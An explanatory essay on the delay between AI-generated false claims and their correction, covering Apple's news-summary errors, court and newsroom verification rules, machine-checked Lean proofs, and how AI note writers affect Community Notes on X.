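# When to check AI output: the delay between AI-generated claims and their correction

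## What the gap between a claim and its correction is

AI systems write news summaries, answer questions and draft reports for a great many people, and some of what they write is false. A person may catch a false statement before anyone reads it, catch it later, or miss it entirely. The *correction delay* is the time between when a claim first appears and when its correction appears. During that time, people can believe the claim, repeat it or act on it. The length of the delay depends heavily on when somebody checks, but also on other factors, as a well-documented case from Apple shows.

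In December 2024 Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for the iPhone, in the UK. One feature combined waiting notifications into a short summary. Within days, a summary under the name of BBC News included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom US police had arrested over the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The other two items in the summary, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate. The BBC complained to Apple that same week, and Apple declined to comment, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. The software developer Willison (2024) linked to that story on 14 December, so the BBC had complained by then.

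An earlier error occurred on 21 November, when a notification merged three New York Times stories and opened with "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister. A journalist at ProPublica, a US investigative outlet, pointed out the error on social media with a screenshot that the BBC could not verify.

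Apple replied to the BBC only in January. According to BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple promised an update that would make clear when AI had written a summary, critics called this inadequate, and a Washington Post columnist reported another bad summary. Apple then switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps. Axios' *Apple pauses AI-generated news alerts after headline notification errors* (2025) dates this to 16 January 2025, about a month after the BBC's complaint and eight weeks after the Netanyahu error.

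Nobody outside Apple knows how many people saw the Mangione headline. TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself* put it at "an unknown number of people". Users could report a bad summary from their phones, but Apple had not disclosed how many did. The number who saw a correction is also unknown. The BBC's own story corrected the claim, but its readers were not necessarily the people who had seen the notification, and neither BBC report mentions any notice to the phones that had displayed it. Sky News' *Apple suspends AI-generated news summaries after criticism over misleading notifications* (2025) reported that, after the suspension, users who had opted in got a message that summaries were "temporarily unavailable", which would not have told them that the Mangione headline was false.

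### Where the time goes

An AI system produces an output containing an error, a reader sees it, somebody notices the error, somebody issues a correction, and the reader sees the correction. The correction delay is the time between the reader seeing the output and seeing the correction. It differs from reader to reader, and it never ends for a reader who doesn't see the correction.

| Interval | In the Apple case | What changes its length |
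|---|---|---|
| Production to display | Probably seconds | A check before release makes it longer |
| Display to noticing | Days at most | Someone looks sooner, or readers can report errors easily |
| Noticing to correction | About a month until Apple suspended the feature | Whoever can fix the output hears of the error and chooses to act |
| Correction to the reader seeing it | Unknown | A channel back to the people who saw the original |

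A *pre-release check* is a check that an output must pass before its intended reader sees it or anyone uses it. It lengthens the first interval but eliminates the other three if the checker catches the error. If the checker misses it, the check has delayed the reader without any benefit. A *post-release correction* is a notice, edit or withdrawal that comes after people have seen the output. By itself, checking after release can do little more than help people notice the error sooner.

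In the Apple case, most of the known delay came after the BBC had found the error and reported it to Apple, the only company that could act on it. More checking in December would have found more bad summaries without obliging Apple to act sooner. Checking summaries before they were displayed would have helped, but it is hard to see where Apple could have done this. As Willison understood it, a small model on each phone wrote the summaries. If so, no editor at Apple or the BBC could have approved the text before it appeared, and adding that check would have required a different product, perhaps one in which publishers wrote the summaries themselves. Willison concluded that nobody should use a language model for headline summaries without human review.

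### Three kinds of output

The gap depends largely on who receives the output. When an AI system's claim goes out to a large audience, there is a fair chance that someone will notice if it is wrong, and there is usually a public place to correct it. But the claim also keeps reaching more people until it is corrected. Newswav's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* reports that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrongly labelled a Metropolitan Police video of a protest as fake, and that the false claim drew two million views.

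An answer to one user is different because often nobody else sees it. The consumer organisation Which? asked several chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", deliberately overstating the £20,000 allowance for this tax-free British savings account. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to pay in more than the rules permit. A user who really believed the allowance was £25,000 would have had no reason to complain, and no one else would have known there was anything to correct.

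Later improvements to the system don't help that customer either. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate and reliable, but some presented outdated information as current, and a few models were plainly inconsistent over time. If a chatbot gets a benefit rule wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, a researcher may record that the error lasted a day, but the person who asked on Sunday still has the wrong answer unless they ask again. The BBC has called the scale of such errors "unknown". One reason, according to The Decoder's report on the BBC's research, is that different users may get entirely different responses to the same question.

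The third kind is a report that someone acts on. Suppose a council asks an AI system to summarise an engineering survey, the summary leaves out a cracked beam, and the council relies on it to reopen a footbridge. The correction needs to arrive before the decision, or while someone can still reverse it. The size of the audience hardly matters. If the council meets a month after the summary, a correction at two weeks is soon enough, but one that comes an hour after the bridge reopens may be too late.

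Outputs can move between these kinds. On X, users commonly reply to a doubtful post with "@grok is this true?", as Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* describes. One person asks, but anyone reading the thread can see the answer. Apple's summaries looked like a broadcast from the BBC, but each phone may have composed its own. The Isa answer becomes the third kind when the customer transfers the money.

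### Terms for what happens to the checker and the reader

*Human oversight* means that a person can examine what an AI system produces and can change, stop or withdraw it. An editor who reads AI-written headlines before publication and can reject them is exercising human oversight. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, told BBC News during the Apple affair that firms had no systematic way "apart from human oversight" to guarantee that their models would never make things up. That guarantee therefore relies heavily on people, who can also make mistakes.

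One source of error is *anchoring*, in which a first answer or number influences a later judgement. An accountant who would have priced a job at £55,000 unaided may settle on £43,000 after seeing an AI estimate of £40,000. Another is the *continued influence effect*, in which false information keeps affecting people's reasoning even after they have seen a correction. Someone may still think of a restaurant's kitchen as dirty after reading, and believing, that a story about food poisoning there was false.

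*Overreliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong, as when a saver pays £25,000 into an Isa because the chatbot did not correct the figure. *Underreliance* is rejecting AI output that is right, as when a doctor dismisses a sound warning about two drugs because the last warning was a false alarm. Making people warier tends to reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, so evaluating a check requires counting the correct outputs people reject as well as the errors they catch. Surveys of trust do not establish which problem is more common. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact (2026), only 20% of British adults said they trusted AI tools to provide accurate and reliable information, but a person can distrust chatbots in general and still accept a particular answer.

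### How large the problem is

Full Fact's October 2026 article *What's the harm?* reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. The article introduced *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study by Full Fact and the University of Westminster. The researchers collected 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated between 1 January 2025 and 31 March 2026 and drew tens of millions of views across the UK. They judged that 94 created a substantively false or misleading understanding and that the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate.

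They then applied a model of harm to the same items and found that 46 had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to a specific consequence, such as social unrest, losses to scams or damage to health. The other 66 had little or no such potential, so at least 48 of the 94 seriously misleading items were unlikely to do much specific damage. Falsity is a weaker guide to harm than one might expect, which matters to anyone with a limited number of checkers.

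The 112 items are a snapshot, not a random sample, and "potential" is the researchers' assessment, not a count of injuries. The collection also combines fabricated audio, manipulated images and AI-generated videos, many of them presumably made to deceive, with false statements from chatbots, which nobody intended. The headline figures pool the two kinds, so the 41% of items with harmful potential is not an estimate for chatbot mistakes. Someone who fakes a video will not submit it for review first, so platforms and fact-checkers can only deal with it once it exists. With unintended errors, the company or the user can decide to check the output before anyone relies on it, and the question of timing is mostly about those cases.

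Some studies have measured honest error directly. DW, the German international broadcaster, reported on a study in which journalists from 22 public service media organisations graded answers about the news from four AI assistants. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and major factual errors in 20%. A year later, Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, presented research commissioned by Gardner's own advocacy group on 151,872 answers to questions about the US midterm elections. Of these answers, 5.1% contained a clear factual error. The drop from 20% to 5.1% doesn't measure progress, because the questions and the grading both differed.

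In Gardner's October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. The rate varied by product, from about one answer in ten for ChatGPT to one in three for Claude. These answers are private and voters have to act by a fixed date, so a correction after election day comes too late to help them.

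### What the disagreement is about

Some people would have a person check each output before release. Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, went further, asking Apple to keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. That standard applies to the whole product rather than to each output, and human newsrooms would fail it too. Others would release first and correct quickly, relying on many readers to find the mistakes, as X does with Community Notes, its system of user-written corrections. Apple's defence was closer to this second approach. Before the suspension, a spokesperson told Sky News that the original story was "a quick tap away" and that user feedback was helping to improve the feature, which in effect left the checking to each reader.

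A third view is that the stakes should set the timing, so that a summary of a football match goes out immediately while a drug dose waits to be checked. A fourth view is that people should form their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, because of the risk of anchoring, which researchers have tested in experiments with AI advice. This may call for *delayed display*, which means holding an output back for a time so that somebody can check it or the person can judge first.

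Much of this disagreement depends on facts. Releasing first looks much better if corrections arrive before most of a claim's eventual audience has seen it, and if the people who read them change their minds. On the first point, Full Fact argues in its 2026 annual report that corrections rarely match the volume and speed of the information they address, and that even small delays can have disproportionate consequences in elections and crises. This is an experienced fact-checker's judgement, not a measurement. The case for checking early depends on whether the checker can see the error at that stage, since some mistakes become apparent only after later events, and on whether seeing the AI's answer impairs the checker's judgement. It also depends on how much the checking costs in wages and how long people wait for answers that were already right.

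## The case for checking before release

If an editor deletes a false sentence before publication, no reader believes it. A correction after release has to reach the people who saw the sentence and change their minds, and in the Apple case it may never have reached them. Supporters of pre-release checks argue that this advantage is large enough to justify making every reader wait. Their argument doesn't depend on checkers being especially good at spotting errors.

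### Newsrooms and courts

Newsrooms checked material before publication long before AI, and many now check AI output the same way. OPB, the public broadcaster in Oregon, requires its journalists and editors to review, verify and approve all AI-generated or AI-assisted material before publication. The Texas Tribune has ruled out publishing AI-generated text without a "rigorous verification and editing process", according to a comparison of newsroom policies by OpenNews, a US network for newsroom developers. British press regulation has a similar effect without a special rule for AI, because the code enforced by the regulator IPSO covers all published content, whatever tools produced it, as Steigenberger explains in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*

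Chatbots are a difficult exception to checking before release, because an editor who can approve one article for a hundred thousand readers can't approve a separate answer for each of them. Poynter's *Our use of artificial intelligence in journalism* (2025), a template policy from a US journalism institute, allows chatbot responses that no human has reviewed, provided that the newsroom builds in safeguards, trains the tool on verified material and monitors it regularly.

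Courts have stricter rules, because lawyers and litigants have filed documents citing cases that a chatbot invented. On 29 July 2026 the Irish High Court issued Practice Direction HC142, which took effect on 1 September. It requires anyone who files a document, with or without a lawyer, to verify its AI-generated content. *Practice Direction HC142* (2026), a guide by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that this means confirming that a cited case exists and that it supports the point. A person must control the process, and asking the same or another generative AI tool to confirm the answer does not count. *High Court expects 'human supervision' of GenAI* (2026), from the Law Society of Ireland, lists penalties that include costs orders against lawyers personally and the loss of a claim or defence.

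The 10th Circuit, a US federal appeals court, now requires human review of every filing that uses AI, as Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. Connecticut's judges require independent verification of AI-produced citations, authorities and evidence, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. In November, a committee advising Pennsylvania's Supreme Court was considering a similar rule, according to the Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026). In England and Wales, a working group has suggested that lawyers' existing duties may be enough for pleadings and written arguments, the law firm Stephenson Harwood reports. Lawyers there would still have to verify AI-assisted work before submitting it, so the disagreement is mainly about whether courts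 need a new rule, rather than when lawyers should check.

Every court filing comes from an identifiable person whom a judge can punish, so that person has a strong reason to check it properly. Most users of AI lack this advantage because nobody puts their name to a chatbot's answer.

### From automatic screening to human approval

Automatic screening is the easiest check to run. A program tests each output against fixed rules or a database, then releases, flags or blocks it, often within a fraction of a second. It could look up every case cited in a legal brief and block the brief if one did not exist, but it could not check whether a real case supports the argument.

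A second model can try to check the output before release, ideally against the source material, and the system withholds or rewrites whatever that model rejects. But the two models may miss the same errors. *M2F* (2026), a project to translate mathematical texts into machine-checkable form, let reviewer models help sort the work but left the decision on each statement to a human expert, because the models could fail in the same ways. The Irish rule against confirming one AI tool's answer with another makes sense for the same reason.

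Human approval means that a person compares the output with its sources before release and is responsible for the result. This is usually the slowest check, but a person can notice a problem that nobody thought to write a rule for. An editor following the news would have known that Mangione had not shot himself and would have stopped Apple's summary saying he had.

### Answers shown word by word

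Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it. This shortens the wait, but the user sees the beginning before anyone or anything can check the whole answer. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together. The answer opens with "Yes, usually" and adds, two hundred words later, that the combination is dangerous for people with kidney disease. A check on the opening alone would find nothing wrong. If the full answer then fails a check, the system can delete the text, but this correction comes a few seconds after release, and the user may already have read the "yes" and closed the window.

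A *hold-back buffer* is a compromise that keeps the newest stretch of text hidden while a screening program examines it, and releases the oldest words as new ones arrive. The wait for the first word is the length of the buffer divided by the writing speed, plus the screening time. If a model writes 20 words a second and screening takes half a second, a 40-word buffer delays the start by 2.5 seconds, while holding back a whole 300-word answer delays it by 15.5 seconds. The 40-word buffer is long enough to catch an invented citation, which fits inside it. It would miss the problem with the medicines, because the "yes" would be on the screen long before the model wrote the warning.

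The trade-off is easier than these numbers suggest because people read more slowly than the model writes, at roughly four words a second. If the system displayed a 300-word answer at that pace from the start, the reader would have reached only the 60th word when the model finished, and a check on the full answer could still stop the other 240. With a five-second wait at the start, the reader would have seen only 40 words. Faster models make it easier still to hold text back, but only for automatic checks, because a few seconds isn't enough time for an editor to approve anything.

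### Machine-checked mathematics

Pre-release checking works best in mathematics, where a computer can verify every step of an argument. People or AI systems can write theorems and proofs in a programming language called Lean. Its kernel, a small program, tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the theorems already proved, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is or how many proofs the kernel has already accepted.

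*Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the Lean Language Reference, describes several levels of assurance. Tick marks in the editor show that the kernel has accepted a proof, but they can appear even when the proof relies on an earlier result that has a gap. A command that lists every axiom behind the theorem exposes such gaps. The strictest check uses a tool named comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, and the tool builds the proof in isolation and confirms that it establishes exactly that statement. The reference recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. Even with comparator, people still have to decide whether the statement in the file means what they intended.

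Matching a formal statement to the original claim is harder than it sounds. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. A Lean version that omits the condition that the set be non-empty is false, because an empty set has no maximum. Another plausible-looking version is trivially true but unrelated to the theorem, and Lean's kernel would still accept a proof of it. In a pilot study, 19% of one leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way. Matching errors were also the most common problem in *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalise research in economics and computation.

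OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication illustrates the division of labour. Matrices are grids of numbers, and the textbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ operations. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4. Anyone checking the 111-page preprint in the traditional way would have to follow all of it. With the Lean version, a reader can concentrate on a statement file, which *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes as short and readable.

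That file defines an algorithm as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, each counted as one step, whose outputs must equal the matrix product exactly. It defines the exponent as the lowest growth rate that such algorithms can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The theorem is that this exponent is 9/4 over every field (a number system with the usual arithmetic). The kernel checks that the theorem follows from these definitions, but a person has to judge whether the definitions describe matrix multiplication as mathematicians understand it.

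Maier did this comparison and found that the preprint's main theorem also covers algorithms that use division, while the Lean version does not. This matters little for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions leaves it unchanged over infinite fields. But the preprint also gives a lower bound of *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for each matrix size, which the Lean check does not cover. Readers who cite that bound, unlike those who cite the exponent, are relying on the manuscript rather than the kernel.

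A second model can do part of this comparison. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), one AI agent translates the Lean statement, without its comments, back into plain English, and a separate judge then compares the translation with the original. Dividing the work prevents a single agent from detecting a mismatch and ignoring it.

*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably a tool can judge whether a Lean project covers a paper's definitions and theorems. Two people classified 98 of these items from three papers by how fully they were covered, and the researchers compared those classifications with their own tool's, using two models as judges. The tool was right on 91.8% of items with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol, but the errors differed. With Gemini, 17.9% of the items it passed as fully formalised were not. With GPT-6 Sol, every pass was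 correct, but the tool passed only 52.4% of the items that were fully formalised.

In a check before release, Gemini would let some bad work through and GPT-6 Sol would block nearly half of the good work. Only seven of the 98 items were fully formalised, so these rates are rough. Repeating the check would hardly help with either model, because three runs gave the same classification for 96 or 97 of the items.

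### Objections and replies

One objection is that approval becomes routine. If one summary in fifty contains an error, an editor who approves everything unread will be right 98% of the time and will rarely learn about the other 2%. Checking already strains newsrooms. Media Helping Media, a journalism training site, reports on a study in which almost every newsroom wanted a human check before publication, but busy senior editors now had to read text line by line for AI mistakes. In *M2F*, the human audit of statements from textbooks led to no edits, which could mean either that every statement was faithful or that the auditor missed some that weren't.

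Supporters can reply that an organisation can test its checkers. An editor-in-chief could add known errors to the queue and count how many the checkers miss, much as airport security inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. *EconCSLib* records who approved each statement and when, which makes people answerable for their approvals but does not show that they read carefully.

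## The case for releasing first and correcting quickly

Checking every output before release delays the true ones along with the false ones, and most are true. At the error rate Gardner found for election questions, reviewing every answer first would have made about nineteen people wait for sound answers for each person it protected from a wrong one. Full Fact's study of AI misinformation also found that many errors have little potential to do harm.

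Readers can also find errors that an editor would miss. An editor may know nothing about bridge inspections or Tamil cinema, but somebody among a few hundred thousand readers probably knows the subject. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, examined a year of Community Notes on X. It found that the volunteers correct spam, adverts and celebrity stories as well as political claims, a far wider range than professional fact-checkers can manage.

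Supporters of releasing first also distrust whoever would do the checking, because a reviewer who can block false statements can also block true ones without the public learning what it missed. When Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, praised X because "they empower their community to decide when posts are potentially misleading", according to OPB's *Meta replaces fact-checking with X-style community notes* (2025). Under the replacement, described in Meta's guide *Community Notes*, contributors decide which notes to write and how to rate them. The R Street Institute, which published *AI Writers on Community Notes*, opposes government-directed fact-checking even where the fact-checkers are right, because it would open a "permanent channel for official pressure on private speech".

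This argument is weaker for AI output than for people's posts, because a company that corrects its chatbot's answers before users see them isn't silencing anybody. Trust is a better reason to involve the public, since ISD found support for Community Notes across the political spectrum, including among some users whose posts had received notes.

None of this helps someone who reads a false claim a day before its correction appears. Supporters accept that corrections are often slow and propose speeding them up. Community Notes is a good test of this approach because X publishes data on every note and, since September 2025, has let AI systems write notes alongside people.

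### How a note reaches the public

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with links to sources. While the note is still hidden from the general public, other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

A majority vote would let the larger political camp decide, so X uses a *bridging algorithm*, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and models each one as a sum:

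rating ≈ baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings. It isn't given the raters' politics, but the viewpoint number closely tracks them, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*).

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning contributors rate two notes. Everyone on the left finds the first note helpful and no one on the right does, so it has 80% support. Three quarters of each group find the second note helpful, so it has 75%. The first note would win a majority vote. But if the left's viewpoint is −1 and the right's is +1, and we ignore the baseline and leniency, the first note has a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of −0.5, so its rating is 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The second has a helpfulness of 0.75 and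 no slant. X compares helpfulness with a threshold, so the second note has a better chance of passing.

The algorithm also pulls each note's score towards zero, so a note needs a fair number of ratings to overcome the pull. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) puts the effective minimum at about ten ratings for a helpful verdict and five for an unhelpful one. X shows helpful notes to everyone under the post. The others stay hidden, and most are labelled "needs more ratings". Some of these have hardly any ratings, while others have plenty of support but only from one side.

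Anyone can publish a false post immediately, but a Community Note correcting it must first pass a check by people with differing views. Community Notes is therefore a post-release correction with its own pre-release check. The check keeps many bad corrections from reaching the public, but it takes time.

### How long people take

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Better with Experience*, measured separately how long posts wait for a first note and how long notes wait for a verdict. They collected 48,295 English-language notes on health posts up to October 2025, when AI writers had barely started. The median waits were similar for every kind of post:

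| Kind of post | From post to first note | From note to verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6.3 hours | 7.3 hours |
| Text and image | 7.1 hours | 6.6 hours |
| Text and video | 6.1 hours | 6.4 hours |

These medians cover only the 6,336 notes that had been rated helpful or not helpful. Almost 87% of the notes had no verdict when the researchers collected the data. Only 10.1% had been rated helpful and were visible to the public, so the typical correction was missing rather than late.

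ISD measured the total time from a post to its helpful note, for posts on any subject. The median was 15.6 hours between March 2024 and March 2025, and an earlier study found 14.3 hours. That is slightly longer than the two waits for health notes combined, although medians don't add up exactly and the samples differ. Most people who see a post see it in its first hours, so a wait this long limits how much of its spread a note can prevent.

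Correcting claims quickly is harder in emergencies. ISD examined 50 widely seen posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck the US in autumn 2024. The posts had more than 111 million views in total, but only 10% had a visible note, after a median of 46 hours. That median is based on five posts, so the finding of low coverage is more reliable. About half of the other 45 posts had a proposed note without enough helpful ratings, and the rest had no proposed note. A faster note writer would have helped mainly with the posts that had no proposed note.

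The balance was different after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. In another sample of 50 posts, all of which made false claims about who the gunman was, just over 20% had a visible note. Almost 15% of the rest had a proposed note waiting, so the main problem was that too few people were writing notes.

More writers or raters would not always help. ISD's analysts reviewed the 25 proposed notes on the 2024 US elections that had drawn the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and within X's standards, but X had shown only two. These notes had plenty of ratings, but the raters disagreed. Raters can also remove a correction after it appears. An influencer who had called Hurricane Milton a "manufactured weather event" asked more than 100,000 followers to vote down the note on the post. Unhelpful ratings surged within the hour, and the note disappeared.

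### How AI writers work

X admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025. These writers are programs built by researchers, hobbyists or X's own team. X labels their notes as AI-generated for raters, and human contributors decide which notes the public sees.

AI writers choose posts from *feeds*, which are lists of posts that users have questioned. A single reply asking Grok whether a post is true can put it in the largest feed, which receives about 24,400 posts a day. As more people formally request a note, the post moves into smaller feeds, the smallest of which receives about 430 a day. The median post was 185 minutes old when it entered the largest feed and 604 minutes old when it entered the smallest.

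New AI writers must pass tests on 50 notes, which check that the links work, that the notes aren't abusive, and that they address the claim without giving opinions. They then start with the smallest feed and earn access to larger ones if raters like their work. This puts them at a disadvantage, because at 604 minutes a post is ten hours old, and people usually wrote the first health note within six or seven hours. X limits newcomers because a bad writer with access to the largest feed could waste a great deal of raters' time.

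The busiest AI writer is the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built. It works in several steps:

- A model predicts which posts could earn a helpful note and discards most of the others.
- Two versions of Grok research the remaining posts, then draft notes or decline to write one.
- Other models reject drafts that seem unhelpful, repeat past mistakes or cite sources that don't match the images in the post.
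- After submission, the program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, in some cases after only three ratings.

As users add information, it can also try again after 45 minutes if it found nothing to submit at first, or after one and three hours if its first note hasn't yet succeeded.

Over four weeks in June 2026, the largest feed supplied 682,889 posts. The program kept 116,649 for research, drafted notes on 76,787 and submitted notes on 8,981. Of those, 946 ended up with a helpful note. The program discarded about seven in eight drafts before any rater saw them, so even a system for correcting things quickly after release depends heavily on automatic checks before release.

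### What the operator reports

Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes per day, from humans and AI combined, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes on X may explain part of the rise. In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones.

Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer had the first surviving note on 60% of posts where it and at least one other writer had both proposed notes. The figure excludes posts where only the Community Writer proposed one. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no proposal from a human. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note, liked it and felt no need to write another. Perhaps nobody would have written one anyway. In that case, AI provided a correction within hours where there would have been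 none, which is a bigger gain than correcting a post sooner than a volunteer would have.

All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, so they are assessing their own system. Outsiders can check much of their account because the notes, the ratings and the Community Writer's code are public. But the paper's speed figures measure how early notes were written. Independent studies are most useful for measuring the time from a note to its verdict, which those figures leave out.

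### What outside researchers found

Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes. On average, 80% of left-leaning raters' ratings of an AI note were "helpful", compared with 68% for a human note. The figures were 90% and 77% among neutral raters, and 73% and 67% among right-leaning raters.

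Despite this, X showed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of the gap. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note, because X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. Late notes attract fewer raters, and the AI notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the gap disappeared.

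The R Street Institute found the opposite pattern in 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. The results differ partly because R Street counted notes on all posts, and people can choose to write about obscure posts that few raters will see. Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes on the same posts, where human notes were shown at twice the rate R Street found. Some of the AI advantage in R Street's figures therefore likely comes from the choice of posts. This problem is smaller, though still present, among notes that received a verdict, where 88.8% of AI notes succeeded against 68.5% of human notes.

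Both studies found that AI writers often correct posts that need no correction. In R Street's data, raters marked "note not needed" in 50.6% of their unhelpful ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. A human rater can stop such a note before the public sees it, which is a good reason to keep the second wait even though it also delays useful notes.

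### The wait for raters

AI has made little difference to how long raters take to reach a verdict. R Street found a median of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.058). About a quarter of notes with a verdict waited more than 15 hours, and a tenth waited about 45 hours or more. The median wait fell from about 7.5 hours to about 5 over the seven months, but it fell for human notes too, so AI authorship can't be the whole explanation.

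Li and Bakker found that AI notes took 7.4 hours to be rated helpful, while human notes took 5.9. Among notes written within an hour of each other, AI notes took 4.6 hours and human notes 5.6. Neither difference was statistically clear, and the second comparison included only 90 helpful notes. AI authorship doesn't seem to make raters much quicker or slower.

AI has shortened the wait for someone to write a note, at least on posts that reach a program early, but the wait for a verdict still depends on people. Fu and colleagues built a system that drafts a health note in under two minutes on average, compared with the six or seven hours people took. If raters then took their usual time, the public would still wait between six and seven and a half hours. Even near-instant writing would remove only about half of the correction delay, and none of it when raters never reach a verdict.

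Asking people to help revise corrections can delay them and make them less likely to succeed. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and then revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes. Revision improved the notes, but they took longer to reach a verdict than other notes, and only 1.8% were judged helpful, against 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, and only 41% of those who rated a first version came back for the second. The comparison is a little unfair, because 76.5% of the posts with collaborative notes had no other kind of note and may have been harder cases or less visible.

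The R Street Institute suggests adding AI raters, trained on past human ratings from across the political spectrum and given less weight than people. This could shorten the remaining delay, but it would also weaken the claim that the public does the correcting, which is already less true than it was. In 2024, between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote at least one note in a typical month, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*, although the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the helpful notes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, told Indicator that people clearly value these notes. That may well be so, but eight programs can share blind spots that thousands of volunteers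 probably don't. Human raters are now the main safeguard against this, and adding AI raters would give part of that job to whoever builds them.

Most AI answers, including private advice like the Isa answer, have no other readers to flag an error, let alone ten to rate a correction. The chatbot's provider could recheck answers after sending them and message anyone who had received a wrong one. That would avoid the wait for raters, but the provider alone would judge the answers, instead of many readers. The argument for releasing private answers first would then depend almost entirely on most of them being right.

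## The case for setting the timing by the stakes

An AI system that is right 99 times in 100 is good enough for football summaries but not for drug doses. Checking everything before release ignores this difference, and so does releasing everything before checking. A third policy is to check before release when an error would do large or irreversible harm, and to check afterwards, or check only a sample, when the harm would be small and easy to fix.

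The main argument for setting the timing by the stakes is that reviewers are scarce. If they spend an hour approving match reports, they have an hour less for checking prescriptions. Full Fact found that many errors do little harm, so reviewers could probably skip a lot of low-value checking.

### A rule for when to check first

Suppose an output has a chance *p* of being wrong, and an error does *H* dollars of harm if nobody corrects it. A later correction undoes some of the harm but leaves a share *k*. Releasing first therefore costs *p* × *H* × *k* per output on average. A check before release catches a share *s* of the errors, so it prevents *p* × *s* × *H* × *k* of harm. It costs *c* for the reviewer's time and *D* for the delay, and the organisation pays both on every output, right or wrong. It should check first when

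*p* × *s* × *H* × *k* > *c* + *D*

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, an uncorrected error does $1,000 of harm, and correcting it after release still leaves 75% of that harm. Checking before release then prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × $1,000 × 0.75 = $6.75 of harm per output, which is worthwhile if the review and the delay together cost $6. If only 0.1% of outputs are wrong, the same $6 check prevents $0.675 of harm, so it is better to release the outputs and check a sample.

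In the first example, the check is only narrowly worth doing. It would not be if the reviewer caught 79% of the errors instead of 90%, or if a correction left 65% of the harm instead of 75%. Few organisations know any of these numbers that precisely, so the rule is most useful when the two sides differ by a factor of ten or more, as they nearly do in the second example.

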